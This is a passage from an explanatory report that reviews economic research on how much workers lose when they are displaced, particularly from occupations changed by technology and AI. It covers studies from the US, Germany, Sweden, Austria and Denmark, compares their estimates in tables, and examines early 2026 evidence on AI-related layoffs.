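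The 45 percent attributed to technology is a share of an average loss of under 8 percent. Technology may explain a different share of the 25 percent loss in Pennsylvania, which was among long-tenured workers in a slump, so the 45 percent should not be applied there.

### Why a changing occupation makes job loss more costly

Suppose the insurance clerk earns $30 an hour at a company that still uses an old claims system. She does the work well, but every other insurer wants clerks who know newer software. The change doesn't reduce her pay while she keeps her job. When she loses it, she no longer qualifies for openings in her occupation, and she takes a job as a receptionist at $24.

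A colleague who knows the newer software might find a clerk's job at $32, because the software makes clerks more productive. Displaced clerks who lack the skill lose $6 an hour and those who have it gain $2, so their average pay falls if more than a quarter lack the skill. Technology can therefore raise pay in an occupation and also make losing a job there more costly. In the American data, average earnings grew faster in occupations with more technological change, and earnings in those occupations also became more unequal.

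The survey results fit this explanation. A one-standard-deviation increase in technological change made displaced workers 14.6 percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paying occupation. About a third of the whole sample did so. In the earnings records, the extra losses were concentrated among people who changed occupation. Technological change made no significant difference to the losses of those who returned to their old one.

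Workers from fast-changing occupations did not take longer to find a new job. Those who found one within seven weeks had about the same extra loss as those who took longer. This suggests that their skills had gone out of date while they were still employed.

In Germany, Schmieder and colleagues found that people who changed occupation often lost pay because they also moved to lower-paying employers. Some of the loss that Braxton and Taska attribute to missing skills could have the same cause, but the Displaced Worker Survey they used does not identify employers.

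The occupations in this research were changing but not disappearing. On average, those with more technological change neither grew nor shrank as a share of employment, and their workers were no more likely to lose their jobs. The results are therefore most relevant where employers keep an occupation but expect its workers to use new AI tools. If AI eliminated the occupation, even workers with up-to-date skills could not return to it.

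### Changing tasks in Germany

Ivanov (2024), in *This Job Ain’t What It Used to Be*, measured what people did at work and not what employers advertised for. He used the Microcensus, a survey of 1 percent of the German population that has repeatedly asked workers to choose their main activity from a list. He grouped the answers into 11 tasks and calculated the share of workers in each of 179 occupations who mainly did each one. The change in an occupation between years t and s is

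distance = 1 − Σⱼ qⱼₜqⱼₛ / √(Σⱼ qⱼₜ² × Σⱼ qⱼₛ²)

where qⱼₜ is the share of workers whose main task was j in year t. The distance is 0 if the shares have not changed, and 1 if the two years have no main task in common.

Suppose 80 percent of clerks mainly type and 20 percent mainly advise customers, and the split later becomes 70 to 30. The distance between the two splits is about 0.013, which was the average for the most exposed quarter of displaced workers in the study. That is a small change to have a large effect on earnings. Ivanov notes that a question about main tasks misses other changes in a job, so the real changes were probably larger.

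The study covers 14,527 West Germans who lost their jobs in plant closures between 1979 and 2010. Ivanov measured how much each worker's occupation had changed between the year the worker entered it and the year before the closure. Yearly earnings, in 1995 euros, fell by about €11,700 for the quarter of workers whose occupations had changed most and by about €4,800 for the quarter whose occupations had changed least.

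This comparison exaggerates the role of changing tasks because the most exposed workers were older and had spent longer in their occupations, and their earnings would have grown more slowly anyway. Ivanov therefore also looked at workers who kept their jobs and found that the more exposed fell behind the less exposed by about €2,450 a year. Subtracting this from the €6,900 gap among displaced workers leaves about €4,450. The most exposed workers thus lost roughly 90 percent more than the least exposed. For the middle half of the sample, the extra loss was 44 percent.

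About half of the extra loss arose because the most exposed workers were less likely to find work. Braxton and Taska found no such effect in the United States. Americans may accept lower-paid jobs sooner because their unemployment benefits run out earlier, but neither study tests this. Among Germans who found work, the most exposed were 9 percentage points more likely to have changed occupation. The extra loss was also more than twice as large for workers aged 41 and over as for younger workers, whereas age made no difference in the American survey.

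The 90 percent figure is probably near the top of the plausible range. When Ivanov counted only task changes in the ten years before the closure, the extra earnings loss was smaller and the effect on employment almost disappeared. The paper is also a preliminary draft.

### The Goldman Sachs comparison

In April 2026, the Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published a more direct comparison of technology with other causes of job loss. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they used long-running American surveys of more than 20,000 people, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most, and counted people who lost jobs in those occupations as displaced by technology.

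Over the ten years after a job loss, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. The resulting gap in pay is slightly smaller than the gap in growth. Suppose three people each earn $50,000, and over ten years the real pay of the one who is never displaced grows by 30 percent, to $65,000. The one who loses a job to technology would then earn about $60,000, or 8 percent less, and the one displaced for another reason would earn about $62,500.

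| | Growth over ten years | Pay after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Never displaced | 30% | $65,000 |
| Displaced for another reason | 25% | $62,500 |
| Displaced from a technology-hit occupation | 20% | $60,000 |

The third person earns 7.7 percent less than the first, not 10 percent less.

Workers from technology-hit occupations took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers. Once re-employed, they earned over 3 percent less than before, while the fall for other displaced workers was negligible, according to Wallace in *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment*. Mei and Rindels attribute the gap mainly to moves into more routine jobs that require less analysis and less contact with people. During recessions, the difference in time unemployed grew by another three weeks. Workers in the technology-hit group who were displaced between the ages of 25 and 35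 also bought homes later and were less likely to be married at any given age.

Losses were about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers, who changed occupation more easily. This and Ivanov's results suggest that older workers lose more from technological displacement, but Braxton and Taska found no difference by age.

Mei and Rindels inferred the role of technology from what happened to an occupation. Someone in a technology-hit occupation who lost their job because their employer lost a big customer would still count as displaced by technology, which could make the estimated difference too small. The comparison is also not an experiment, so people in routine occupations may differ from other workers in ways that would have slowed their pay growth anyway, which would make the difference too large. The 5-point gap between the two displaced groups is more informative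 here than the 10-point gap because it avoids using people who have never been displaced, the kind of comparison group that Krolikowski criticised. The surveys mostly cover jobs lost to earlier technologies, not to AI, despite the headline on Wallace's article.

The table sets these estimates side by side. The last column is the extra loss as a share of the smaller one.

| Source | Loss with little or no technological change | Loss with more | Extra loss |
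|---|---|---|---|
| Braxton and Taska, simulation | 4.2% of earnings | 7.6% of earnings | 83% |
| Braxton and Taska, earnings records | $24,700 over five years | $40,900 over five years | 65% |
| Ivanov, most and least exposed | €4,800 a year | €9,200 a year | About 90% |
| Goldman Sachs, reported by Lichtenberg | 5 points of growth over ten years | 10 points of growth over ten years | About 100% |

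The estimates are closer than one would expect, given how differently the researchers defined technological change, and some of the agreement is probably luck. Still, it seems fairly safe to say that job loss costs workers more in occupations that technology has changed or shrunk. How much more is less certain, because the researchers couldn't assign technological change at random.

### When machines take over the work

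How much automation harms workers in an occupation depends partly on how much of their work it takes over. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which sharply reduced the demand for operators, with software that only handles an academic's expense reports. The academic can spend the time saved on research or teaching and may become more valuable, while the operators had little other work in their occupation to move to.

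Feigenbaum and Gross studied what happened to telephone operators in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the American telephone network, in different cities at different times. Most operators were young women. Ten years after their city switched over, those who had been operators at the time were less likely to be working, and those who had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. But young women who entered the labour market after the switch were just as likely to find work as before, because clerical and service jobs grew. The harm fell on the people who already held the jobs, so it would not have shown up in young women's employment rate.

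In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2023) followed workers at Dutch firms that suddenly spent much more on automation. These workers became more likely to leave, and they lost earnings mainly because they spent more days without work, not because their daily pay fell. Older workers lost more than younger ones. Far fewer people left than in a mass layoff, and they left more gradually.

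In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues tried to cover many technologies at once, using a three-step method to link patents to Americans' earnings.

1. They used the language model GPT-4 to classify each occupation's tasks as routine or non-routine.
2. They compared the text of important patents with the descriptions of those tasks. They treated inventions that resembled routine tasks as labour-saving, and those that resembled non-routine tasks as labour-augmenting, meaning that they help people do the work.
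3. They matched the patents to the industry that produced them and followed workers in Social Security records from 1981 to 2016. This let them compare people in the same occupation whose industries had invented more or less technology related to their work.

This method classifies claims-processing clerks and parking attendants as exposed to labour-saving inventions, and architects as exposed to a labour-augmenting invention that estimates construction costs.

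Moving from the median to the 90th percentile of exposure to labour-saving technology lowered a worker's total earnings over the next five years by 2.2 to 2.9 percent. For comparison, Kogan and colleagues note that average five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 percentage points in the Great Recession. The loss was about the same for young and old, for high and low earners, and for people with and without degrees. More than half of the loss came from workers who changed employers and took a large cut in earnings, and most of them had probably not left by choice. The average loss therefore combines large losses for a few people with small ones for many.

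Labour-augmenting technology also hurt some of the people already in the job. Employment in the exposed occupations grew, and new entrants earned 2.4 to 4.1 percent more relative to existing workers. But existing workers earned 1 to 1.7 percent less, and the best-paid 5 percent in each job earned 4.6 percent less. Kogan and colleagues think the best-paid workers lost the most because they had the most skill with the old technology. An AI tool that makes an occupation more productive could have the same effect, even if nobody uses it to cut jobs.

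Firms may develop labour-saving technology for jobs whose pay was due to fall anyway. To address this, Kogan and colleagues predicted each occupation's exposure from earlier inventions in other fields of technology, and got similar estimates. The data show when an invention was patented but not when employers began to use it, so the timing of the effects is less reliable than their direction. Workers in the same industries whose own tasks were not exposed earned more as productivity rose.

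### Why slow decline costs less on average

In Sweden, Edin and colleagues followed everyone who worked in a declining occupation in 1985, whether or not they later lost a job. By 2013, these workers had earned 5 percent less in total than people of similar age, education and earlier pay. The difference was only 2 percent when the comparison workers also came from similar occupations and industries. Both figures may overstate the absolute loss, because technology probably raised the earnings of people in the comparison group.

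The gap between the 2 to 5 percent loss in Sweden and the 25 percent loss in Pennsylvania is smaller than it looks because the figures cover different periods. The Swedish figure is a share of earnings over 28 years, so it equals 0.6 to 1.4 years of average pay. The Pennsylvania figure is the loss in the fifth year after a layoff, and Jacobson and colleagues estimate the total loss up to retirement at more than three years of pre-layoff earnings. The difference is still large, although the Pennsylvania total is a present value and the Swedish one is not.

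The results differ mainly because the studies count different workers. Suppose that 15 of every 100 people in a declining occupation lose their jobs suddenly and earn 20 percent less over their careers, while the other 85 earn 1 percent less. The average loss is just under 4 percent, which is within the Swedish range. So the average loss can be small even when displaced workers lose a lot.

Slow decline also gives people time to adjust. In the Swedish study, employment grew 20 to 40 log points less in declining occupations than in others, a difference of about 1 percent a year. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so employers can often shrink an occupation this slowly just by hiring fewer people. Workers can also look for something better while they still have a job. Many of the Swedish workers left their occupations, which probably helped keep pay up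 for those who stayed.

None of this would help much if the decline were fast. If AI cut employment in an occupation by 30 percent in three years, retirement at the same rate would account for only 7.5 of those 30 percentage points. The rest would come from people who left for other work or lost their jobs, and many of them would be looking for new jobs at the same time.

Losses also varied with pay. The lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation lost 8 to 11 percent of their career earnings, or roughly two to three years of pay. A simple theory predicts the opposite, which Edin and colleagues illustrate with typists who could become cashiers. If changing jobs cost nothing, the best typists would lose most from a fall in demand for typing, because few of them would be equally good cashiers. The actual pattern makes sense if good workers find a new occupation more easily, while weaker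 ones stay until they lose their jobs and then search for longer. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost time in work, and retraining for just under a tenth.

Kogan and colleagues found no such difference between high- and low-paid workers exposed to labour-saving technology in the United States, so the Swedish pattern may not apply everywhere. Sweden also had strong unions and spent heavily on retraining, which may have kept the average loss down. Edin and colleagues also found modest losses in an earlier American comparison, but with more uncertainty.

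Someone can also lose a job suddenly in an occupation that has been declining for years. The economist Sarah Bana found that displaced workers clearly tended to fare worse when demand for their occupation was falling. She argues that help for displaced workers should not focus on declining industries, because workers' difficulties depend more on their skills than on what their employer produced. By that reasoning, a clerk displaced from a growing hospital may need as much help as one displaced from a failing insurer.

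Technology can also reduce the earnings of people who never lose their jobs, by removing the better jobs they expected to move into. *Automation, Career Values, and Political Preferences* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) uses the résumés of about 16 million Americans to estimate the career value of each occupation, which includes what people earn in it and in the jobs they are likely to move to later. In areas that adopted more industrial robots, career values fell, and for less-skilled workers much of the fall came from fewer moves into better-paid occupations. If AI took over a claims supervisor's work, a clerk who had expected to become a supervisor could keep her job and pay and still earn much less over her career.

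## Do findings about factory workers carry over to office workers?

The people in the best-known studies of job loss differ from most of the people whose work AI can do. Most of the displaced workers in the Pennsylvania earnings study were men, and most worked in manufacturing. Sullivan and von Wachter could examine deaths only among men. Illing, Schmieder and Trenkle (2023) point out in *The Gender Gap in Earnings Losses after Job Displacement* that economists have often left women out of this research or treated them as a side issue.

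AI exposure is highest in office jobs. The white-collar share of a country's workforce accounts for 91 percent of the variation in exposure between countries, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026). *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares six measures of occupational exposure, and exposure rises with salary on the four most recent but not on the two older ones.

Factory workers are now a minority of displaced workers. Only 19 percent of the long-tenured Americans displaced from 2023 to 2025 lost manufacturing jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026).

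Factory workers may have lost so much because they worked in well-paid, shrinking industries in places with few other jobs. In that case, most office workers should lose less. But if factory workers lost so much because they were older and had few other options, some office workers could lose just as much.

### Estimating a different loss for each kind of worker

*The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2026) examines which workers lose most, using Swedish records on about 180,000 people who lost their jobs in 21,000 workplace closures between 1997 and 2014. They were aged 24 to 60 and had worked at the closed workplace for at least three years. Only 37 percent were in manufacturing, and about a third were women. They earned 24 percent less than similar workers at workplaces that stayed open in the year after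 the closure, and 8 percent less after ten years.

Workers differ in many ways at once. Those with less schooling are often older, for example, and factories are often in small towns. Checking one characteristic at a time would miss how these combine, while checking every combination would turn up some large differences by chance. Athey and colleagues therefore used a causal forest, a method that searches for groups with different losses and then tests them on people it did not use in the search:

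1. Draw half of the data at random, and set half of that aside.
2. In the remaining part, find the characteristic that best separates large losses from small ones. Suppose workers over 50 lose 35 percent and younger workers 18 percent, while men and women lose almost the same. The program would split the workers by age. It then looks for the best split within each age group, which might be industry for the older workers and schooling for the younger ones. It continues until the groups are small. The result is called a tree.
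3. Measure the loss in each final group using the data set aside in step 1. If a split looked important only by chance, the difference will usually disappear here.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times with different random draws, and combine the trees into a forest.

The researchers predicted each person's loss using only forests built without data from that person's workplace. They used these predictions only to rank people and divide them into ten equal groups, then measured each group's actual loss against its comparison workers.

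### Who lost most in Sweden

| | Least affected tenth | Most affected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings loss in the first year | 5.9% | 46% |
| Total loss over seven years | 0.36 years of old earnings | 1.98 years of old earnings |

The most affected workers lost so much mainly because many of them had no job. Those with losses nearer the middle were more likely to move into lower-paid work. The most affected group had also earned less than average before the closures, and similar workers who kept their jobs had unusually poor earnings growth, so the loss of especially good careers doesn't explain why this group's losses were so large.

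Older workers lost more at every level of schooling, and less-educated workers lost more at every age. Young people with at least a bachelor's degree lost less than 10 percent of their earnings in the first year, while older people who had not finished high school lost more than 40 percent. Age also matters in the United States, where 73 percent of long-tenured displaced workers aged 25 to 54 were working again in January 2026, compared with 57 percent of those aged 55 to 64. Some of the older group may have chosen to retire, but The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers’ careers early* describes research in which over-55s in AI-exposed jobs were increasingly becoming unemployed rather than retiring.

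Age and schooling still leave much of the variation in losses unexplained. The worst-affected quarter of 30-year-old Swedish graduates lost more than the least-affected quarter of 55-year-olds who had only compulsory schooling. Much of the difference between people of the same age and schooling was linked to their industry and where they lived.

Manufacturing workers lost about 33 percent of their earnings in the first year after displacement, compared with 22 percent for all displaced workers in the same test sample. After Athey and colleagues adjusted for differences between workers, manufacturing made up the entire quarter of industries with the largest losses and none of the quarter with the smallest. This is good evidence that results from factories overstate the average loss elsewhere. But high pay premiums, low staff turnover and falling employment also predicted larger losses outside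 manufacturing, so people laid off by a shrinking, well-paying bank could lose more than most displaced office workers.

The places where displaced workers lost the most had about one-seventh the population density of the places where they lost the least, and unemployment of about 10 percent compared with 6 percent. Displaced workers rarely moved away to find work. Weak local job markets most hurt people who were already likely to do badly, while those with favourable characteristics lost little wherever they lived.

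The best simple rule for identifying the hardest-hit workers used their age and how routine their jobs were. An older clerk doing routine work in a small town shares several disadvantages with the factory workers in earlier studies, while a young analyst in Stockholm shares almost none. Losses differ between countries, so the Swedish percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the same characteristics may still matter.

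### Office workers and women who lost more

*Does the Color of the Collar Matter?* (Schwerdt, Ichino and colleagues, 2008) found that office workers in Austria lost more than manual workers when their workplaces closed. The study matched 5,570 people aged 35 to 50 whose workplaces closed between 1982 and 1988 to similar workers at firms that survived.

| Average loss 6 to 10 years after the closure | White-collar | Blue-collar |
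|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a job | 13.7 points lower | 4.6 points lower |
| Daily pay of those in work | 7.5% lower | 0.6% lower |

Schwerdt and colleagues suggest that white-collar pay depends more than blue-collar pay on knowledge of one firm and on promotions within it. A manual worker paid by the piece can earn about the same at another firm, but an office worker may lose her place on a career ladder.

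The Austrian and Swedish results do not directly contradict each other. Many white-collar workers are clerks without degrees, so comparing workers by type of job is different from comparing them by schooling. The Austrian sample also leaves out young graduates, who did especially well in Sweden. The Swedish study is larger and more recent, which makes it the better general guide. Still, forecasters should not assume that losses will be small for a 45-year-old manager who has spent her career at one company.

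Results from men may also understate what women lose. Illing and colleagues studied 80,655 married Germans who lost their jobs in mass layoffs or closures between 2002 and 2012. Men and women both lost about 25 percent of their earnings over four years. But more of the women had worked part-time or in low-paying industries, and people in such jobs usually lose less. Women lost about 35 percent more than men who had lost similar jobs. After five years, women's full-time wages were about 15 log points lower than expected, compared with 7 for men.

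The gap was much wider among parents of young children. Some of it probably reflects the hours people wanted, since displaced women were 11 percentage points less likely than similar men to look for full-time work, and mothers 27 points less likely. The figures do not show how many would have wanted full-time work with more childcare. Athey and colleagues also predict larger losses for women than for men in the same industries and places. The overall difference in Sweden was small because women tended to work where losses were smaller.

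### An index of the capacity to adapt

Few studies follow people displaced from the office jobs most exposed to AI. As a substitute, Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. The score has four equally weighted parts:

- **Savings.** This is the median worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt.
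- **Age.** A larger share of workers aged 55 or over lowers the score.
- **Local job density.** Occupations score higher if their workers tend to live where there are many jobs of any kind per square mile.
- **Skill transferability.** This measures how closely an occupation's skills match those used in other occupations, giving more weight to large and growing ones.

For occupation i, skill transferability is

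Tᵢ = Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)sᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)

where Eⱼ is employment in occupation j, gⱼ is its officially projected growth from 2024 to 2034, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the skills used in the two occupations. Manning and Aguirre put the four parts on a common scale, averaged them and ranked the results from 0 to 100. A score of 75 means that an occupation's average worker is better placed than 75 percent of American workers.

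Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, compared occupations' scores for capacity to adapt with their exposure to AI, rated by what GPT-4-class language models could do. More exposed occupations tended to have higher capacity (a correlation of 0.50). Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity. But 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, were in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. Most of these occupations were clerical, and 86 percent of the people in them were women.

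| Occupation | AI exposure | Capacity to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 54 | 30 | 229,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |

The 6.1 million figure counts everyone in certain occupations, whether or not they would struggle individually. Some office clerks have more savings than some marketing managers. The insurance clerk from the earlier examples is left out because her occupation scores 30, above the cut-off of 25, but she could easily be worse off than many people who are counted. The main index also leaves out how routine the work is, which was one of the better predictors of large losses in Sweden.

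### When a professional's other options are exposed too

Manning and Aguirre did not test whether displaced workers with high scores recovered faster, so their scores do not establish that AI will mostly displace people who can cope. They chose the score's four parts because earlier research had linked them to the costs of job loss, but that research mostly studied local events that left similar jobs elsewhere intact. Skill transferability, one of those parts, does not measure how often people have moved between occupations, and the score does not account for whether AI could also do the work in the occupations they might move to.

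Suppose an analyst and a hospital aide can each move into one of two other occupations, an office job exposed to AI or a care job that is not. The two occupations are the same size, and neither is growing. The analyst's skills match the office job at 0.9 and the care job at 0.5, and the aide's scores are the reverse. Both start with a transferability of 0.7. If AI then halves employment in the office job, the analyst's transferability falls to 0.63 and the aide's rises to 0.77. The aide's rises even though there are fewer jobs, because the formula measures the average fit with the jobs that remain, not how many there are.

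In Sweden, the workers who recovered best were more likely than others to return to the industry where they had lost their job, but no more likely to switch to a new one. If AI reduces hiring across an industry, returning to it becomes harder. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index may be less informative if AI affects related occupations at the same time, because the number of available jobs could then matter more than a worker's own characteristics.

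Skills also contribute less to the hopeful result than savings or local job density do. AI exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings, 0.43 with local job density and 0.23 with skill transferability. Savings help people pay their bills and search for longer, but Manning and Aguirre find little evidence that they lead to better-paid jobs. They cite a study in which severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened people's job searches without meaningfully raising their next wage. Someone with a high score may therefore still face a large loss of earnings but have the savings to cope with it.

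American re-employment rates do not show a clear advantage for professionals either. In January 2026, 65 percent of people displaced from management and professional jobs were working, about the same as for people displaced from production and transport jobs, compared with 69 percent for sales and office jobs. Two years earlier, the rate was 56 percent for managers and business and financial staff, 72 percent for other professionals and 68 percent for office support workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job and employment status* (2024). These rates are only a weak test of the index because they don't measure pay, and people with savings can afford to wait for a better offer.

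The best reply to these doubts is that education and savings have cushioned job loss in most past episodes. In Sweden, workers with more schooling lost less at every age, and the best-placed workers lost little even in weak local markets. In the Goldman Sachs comparison reported by Fortune (2026), college-educated workers were also among those who lost about half as much as others displaced by technology. Manning and Aguirre cite Danish research in which households cut their spending by only 30 percent of the income they lost, partly because they drew on savings. Savings help regardless of which occupations survive, but they run out if the job search lasts long enough.

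The evidence on education is less consistent than the evidence on savings. Manning and Aguirre also cite a study by Braga in which wages fell by 20 percent for displaced workers with bachelor's degrees and by only 3 percent for those who had not finished high school. This result may differ from Sweden's because graduates can lose more pay per hour and still lose less in total if they find work sooner. But that depends on employers still wanting graduates. If AI reduces that demand, savings would still help a displaced analyst pay her rent, but the small losses of earlier graduates would not reliably predict her future earnings.

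## What has happened so far to workers in jobs exposed to AI?

Americans who recently lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations are taking longer to find work than other displaced workers, but there do not yet seem to be many of them. The clearest change so far is among people in their early twenties, and it comes mostly from employers hiring fewer of them into exposed jobs, not from layoffs.

### People displaced from exposed jobs since 2025

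In October 2026 the Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei published early estimates for people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025. They took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new job and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing the old one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people, who also held fewer temporary jobs before returning. Goldman's April research, covered by Fortune, found a similar delay of about a month for people displaced by earlier technologies.

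Like the April research, this comparison includes people who lost their jobs for any reason, so it does not show that AI caused the layoffs. It also does not show why the searches took longer. AI could lengthen the insurance clerk's search by reducing the number of clerks other insurers need. But office workers may also search longer than warehouse workers because they have more savings or narrower skills, or because office hiring has been weak for other reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare her with people who lost the same kind of job before AI spread.

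No one can know yet whether these workers will earn less in ten years, and even the one-year figure is uncertain. Goldman used the government's Displaced Worker Survey, whose latest interviews took place in January 2026, at most about a year after people lost jobs in 2025. The estimate therefore probably relies on the few who lost jobs early in 2025, or on a projection from shorter periods. The survey covers about 60,000 households, or one in every 2,200 in the country, so its count of 7.4 million displaced workers is based on interviews with only about 3,000 of them. A small fraction of those 3,000 lost an exposed job in 2025.

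A month's delay in finding work would do little lasting harm by itself. In the German study of benefit rules, each extra month out of work lowered the daily wage in the next job by about 0.8 percent, and the effect faded within five years. If these workers' earnings do stay lower, it will more likely be because their new jobs are worse.

### All displaced workers in the 2026 survey

The survey's main results cover displaced workers in every occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million of them, up from 6.3 million in the round covering 2021 to 2023. Of the 7.4 million, 3.3 million were long-tenured workers, 746,000 more than in the earlier round. Manufacturing accounted for 215,000 of that increase, so a good part of it probably had little to do with AI.

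In January 2026, 66 percent of long-tenured workers who had lost their jobs were working again, the same share as two years earlier. The share was still much lower among older workers, at 39 percent for those 65 and over compared with 73 percent for those aged 25 to 54.

Among displaced workers who had gone from one full-time job to another, 49 percent were earning at least as much as before, compared with 62 percent in the earlier round of the survey. Lichtenberg writes that this figure already reflects pay losses from technology, but it isn't broken down by exposure to AI. Inflation may also explain some of the drop. The survey compares dollar amounts, and wages were rising faster in 2021 to 2023, which made it easier to match an old salary.

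Among people displaced from professional and related occupations, the share who were unemployed rose to 20 percent. This is weak evidence of a problem specific to office work, because the group includes nurses and teachers as well as programmers.

### How many layoffs do employers blame on AI?

Employers cited AI for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That was about 21 percent of all cuts, and more than for any other reason. The monthly figures vary widely. AI was the leading reason in every month from March to July, but employers cited it for only 3,462 cuts in August, after an average of about 16,000 a month from January to July, according to the firm's *August Challenger Report* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman's count for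 October was about 1,200.

The swings in job cuts attributed to AI probably reflect the timing of a few large announcements and what executives think investors want to hear, since AI did not become less capable over the summer. Some of these cuts also seem to be meant to free up cash for AI investments, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

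Employers' statements can also omit jobs affected by AI. Human resources executives say that firms are responding to AI more by merging roles and avoiding hiring, which they don't need to announce, than by laying workers off.

Even at face value, the attributed layoffs are a small part of all displacement:

| | Average per month |
|---|---|
| All displaced workers, 2023–25 | 206,000 |
| Layoffs attributed to AI, May 2023 to October 2026 (Goldman's count) | 5,000 |
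| Announced cuts attributed to AI, January to September 2026 | 13,000 |
| Net jobs lost to AI, spring 2026 (Goldman's estimate) | 11,000 |

The last figure comes from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*. Goldman had put it at 16,000 two months earlier. The last figure is an estimate of net job losses, after subtracting jobs that AI helped to create, so it does not show how many people lost a job.

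These numbers could rise quickly. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects many of the layoffs to be delayed until a recession.

### Do exposed workers fare worse than others?

Unemployment has not risen faster in the occupations most exposed to AI, as it should have if AI were already displacing people on a large scale. SIEPR sorted American workers into five groups by their occupation's exposure. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed, which suggests that the whole job market is weakening.

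This comparison leaves out some people without jobs. Statisticians assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted in any occupation. People who give up looking for work are also left out of the unemployment rate.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied workers' actual use of AI instead of their exposure to it. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, such as office clerk, software developer and customer support specialist, at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Two years after the launch, the two groups' earnings and hours had not diverged. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than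 2 percent.

The comparison of workplaces is better evidence on displacement because it includes people who left. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use created and cut jobs at about the same rate as others, and the mix of people they hired and lost did not change either. But the work did change. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI policies had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output, and 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other parts of their jobs.

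This is strong evidence that chatbots had not led adopting employers in Denmark to cut staff by the end of 2024. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because AI has improved a lot since 2024. The method would also miss harm outside the adopting firms. If a firm without chatbots loses business to firms that have them and lays people off, employment at the adopting firms looks better by comparison.

### How much job loss could the null results hide?

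A study can find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates how much job loss could fit within the margin of error of two American comparisons.

They start from how much people use AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers reported using generative AI for 4 to 6 percent of their working hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Each hour of use thus saved a little over a third of an hour. Meng and Chen then ask what would happen if employers converted all the saved time into lower employment. In their model,

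change in log employment = −q × share of working hours spent using AI

where q measures how strongly employment responds. Full conversion corresponds to a q of about 0.36. In an occupation where people use AI for 10 percent of their hours, employment would then be about 3.5 percent lower.

Meng and Chen then estimated q from real employment figures by repeating a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, with data from the government's monthly household survey. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1 percent more in the more exposed occupations than in the others. That estimate shows no job loss, but its margin of error ran from about 5 percent less growth to 8 percent more, and the lower end corresponds to a q of 0.39. Because 0.39 is above the benchmark of 0.36, the data can't rule out that employers had converted every saved hour into fewer jobs. In the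 other comparison, the upper limit for q was 0.45, even further above its benchmark of 0.35.

Full conversion of saved time into job losses is not the most likely reading, because the middle estimate in the Budget Lab comparison points to no loss. The calculation also assumes that employment responds to AI use in the same way in every occupation, and Meng and Chen chose several details of the method after seeing results. Still, saved time of 1.4 to 2.2 percent would correspond to roughly 2 to 3.5 million jobs in a workforce of about 160 million. The surveys would show much the same null results whether AI had removed a large number of jobs or none.

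### Are older workers leaving early?

The Next Web's report that AI is ending older workers' careers early is based on a short study by a Boston College economist, *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (Sanzenbacher, 2026). Sanzenbacher used the monthly household survey to see whether Americans aged 55 and over who had a job were still working a year later. He scored their occupations for AI exposure from 0 to 100 and compared people interviewed before ChatGPT's launch with those interviewed after.

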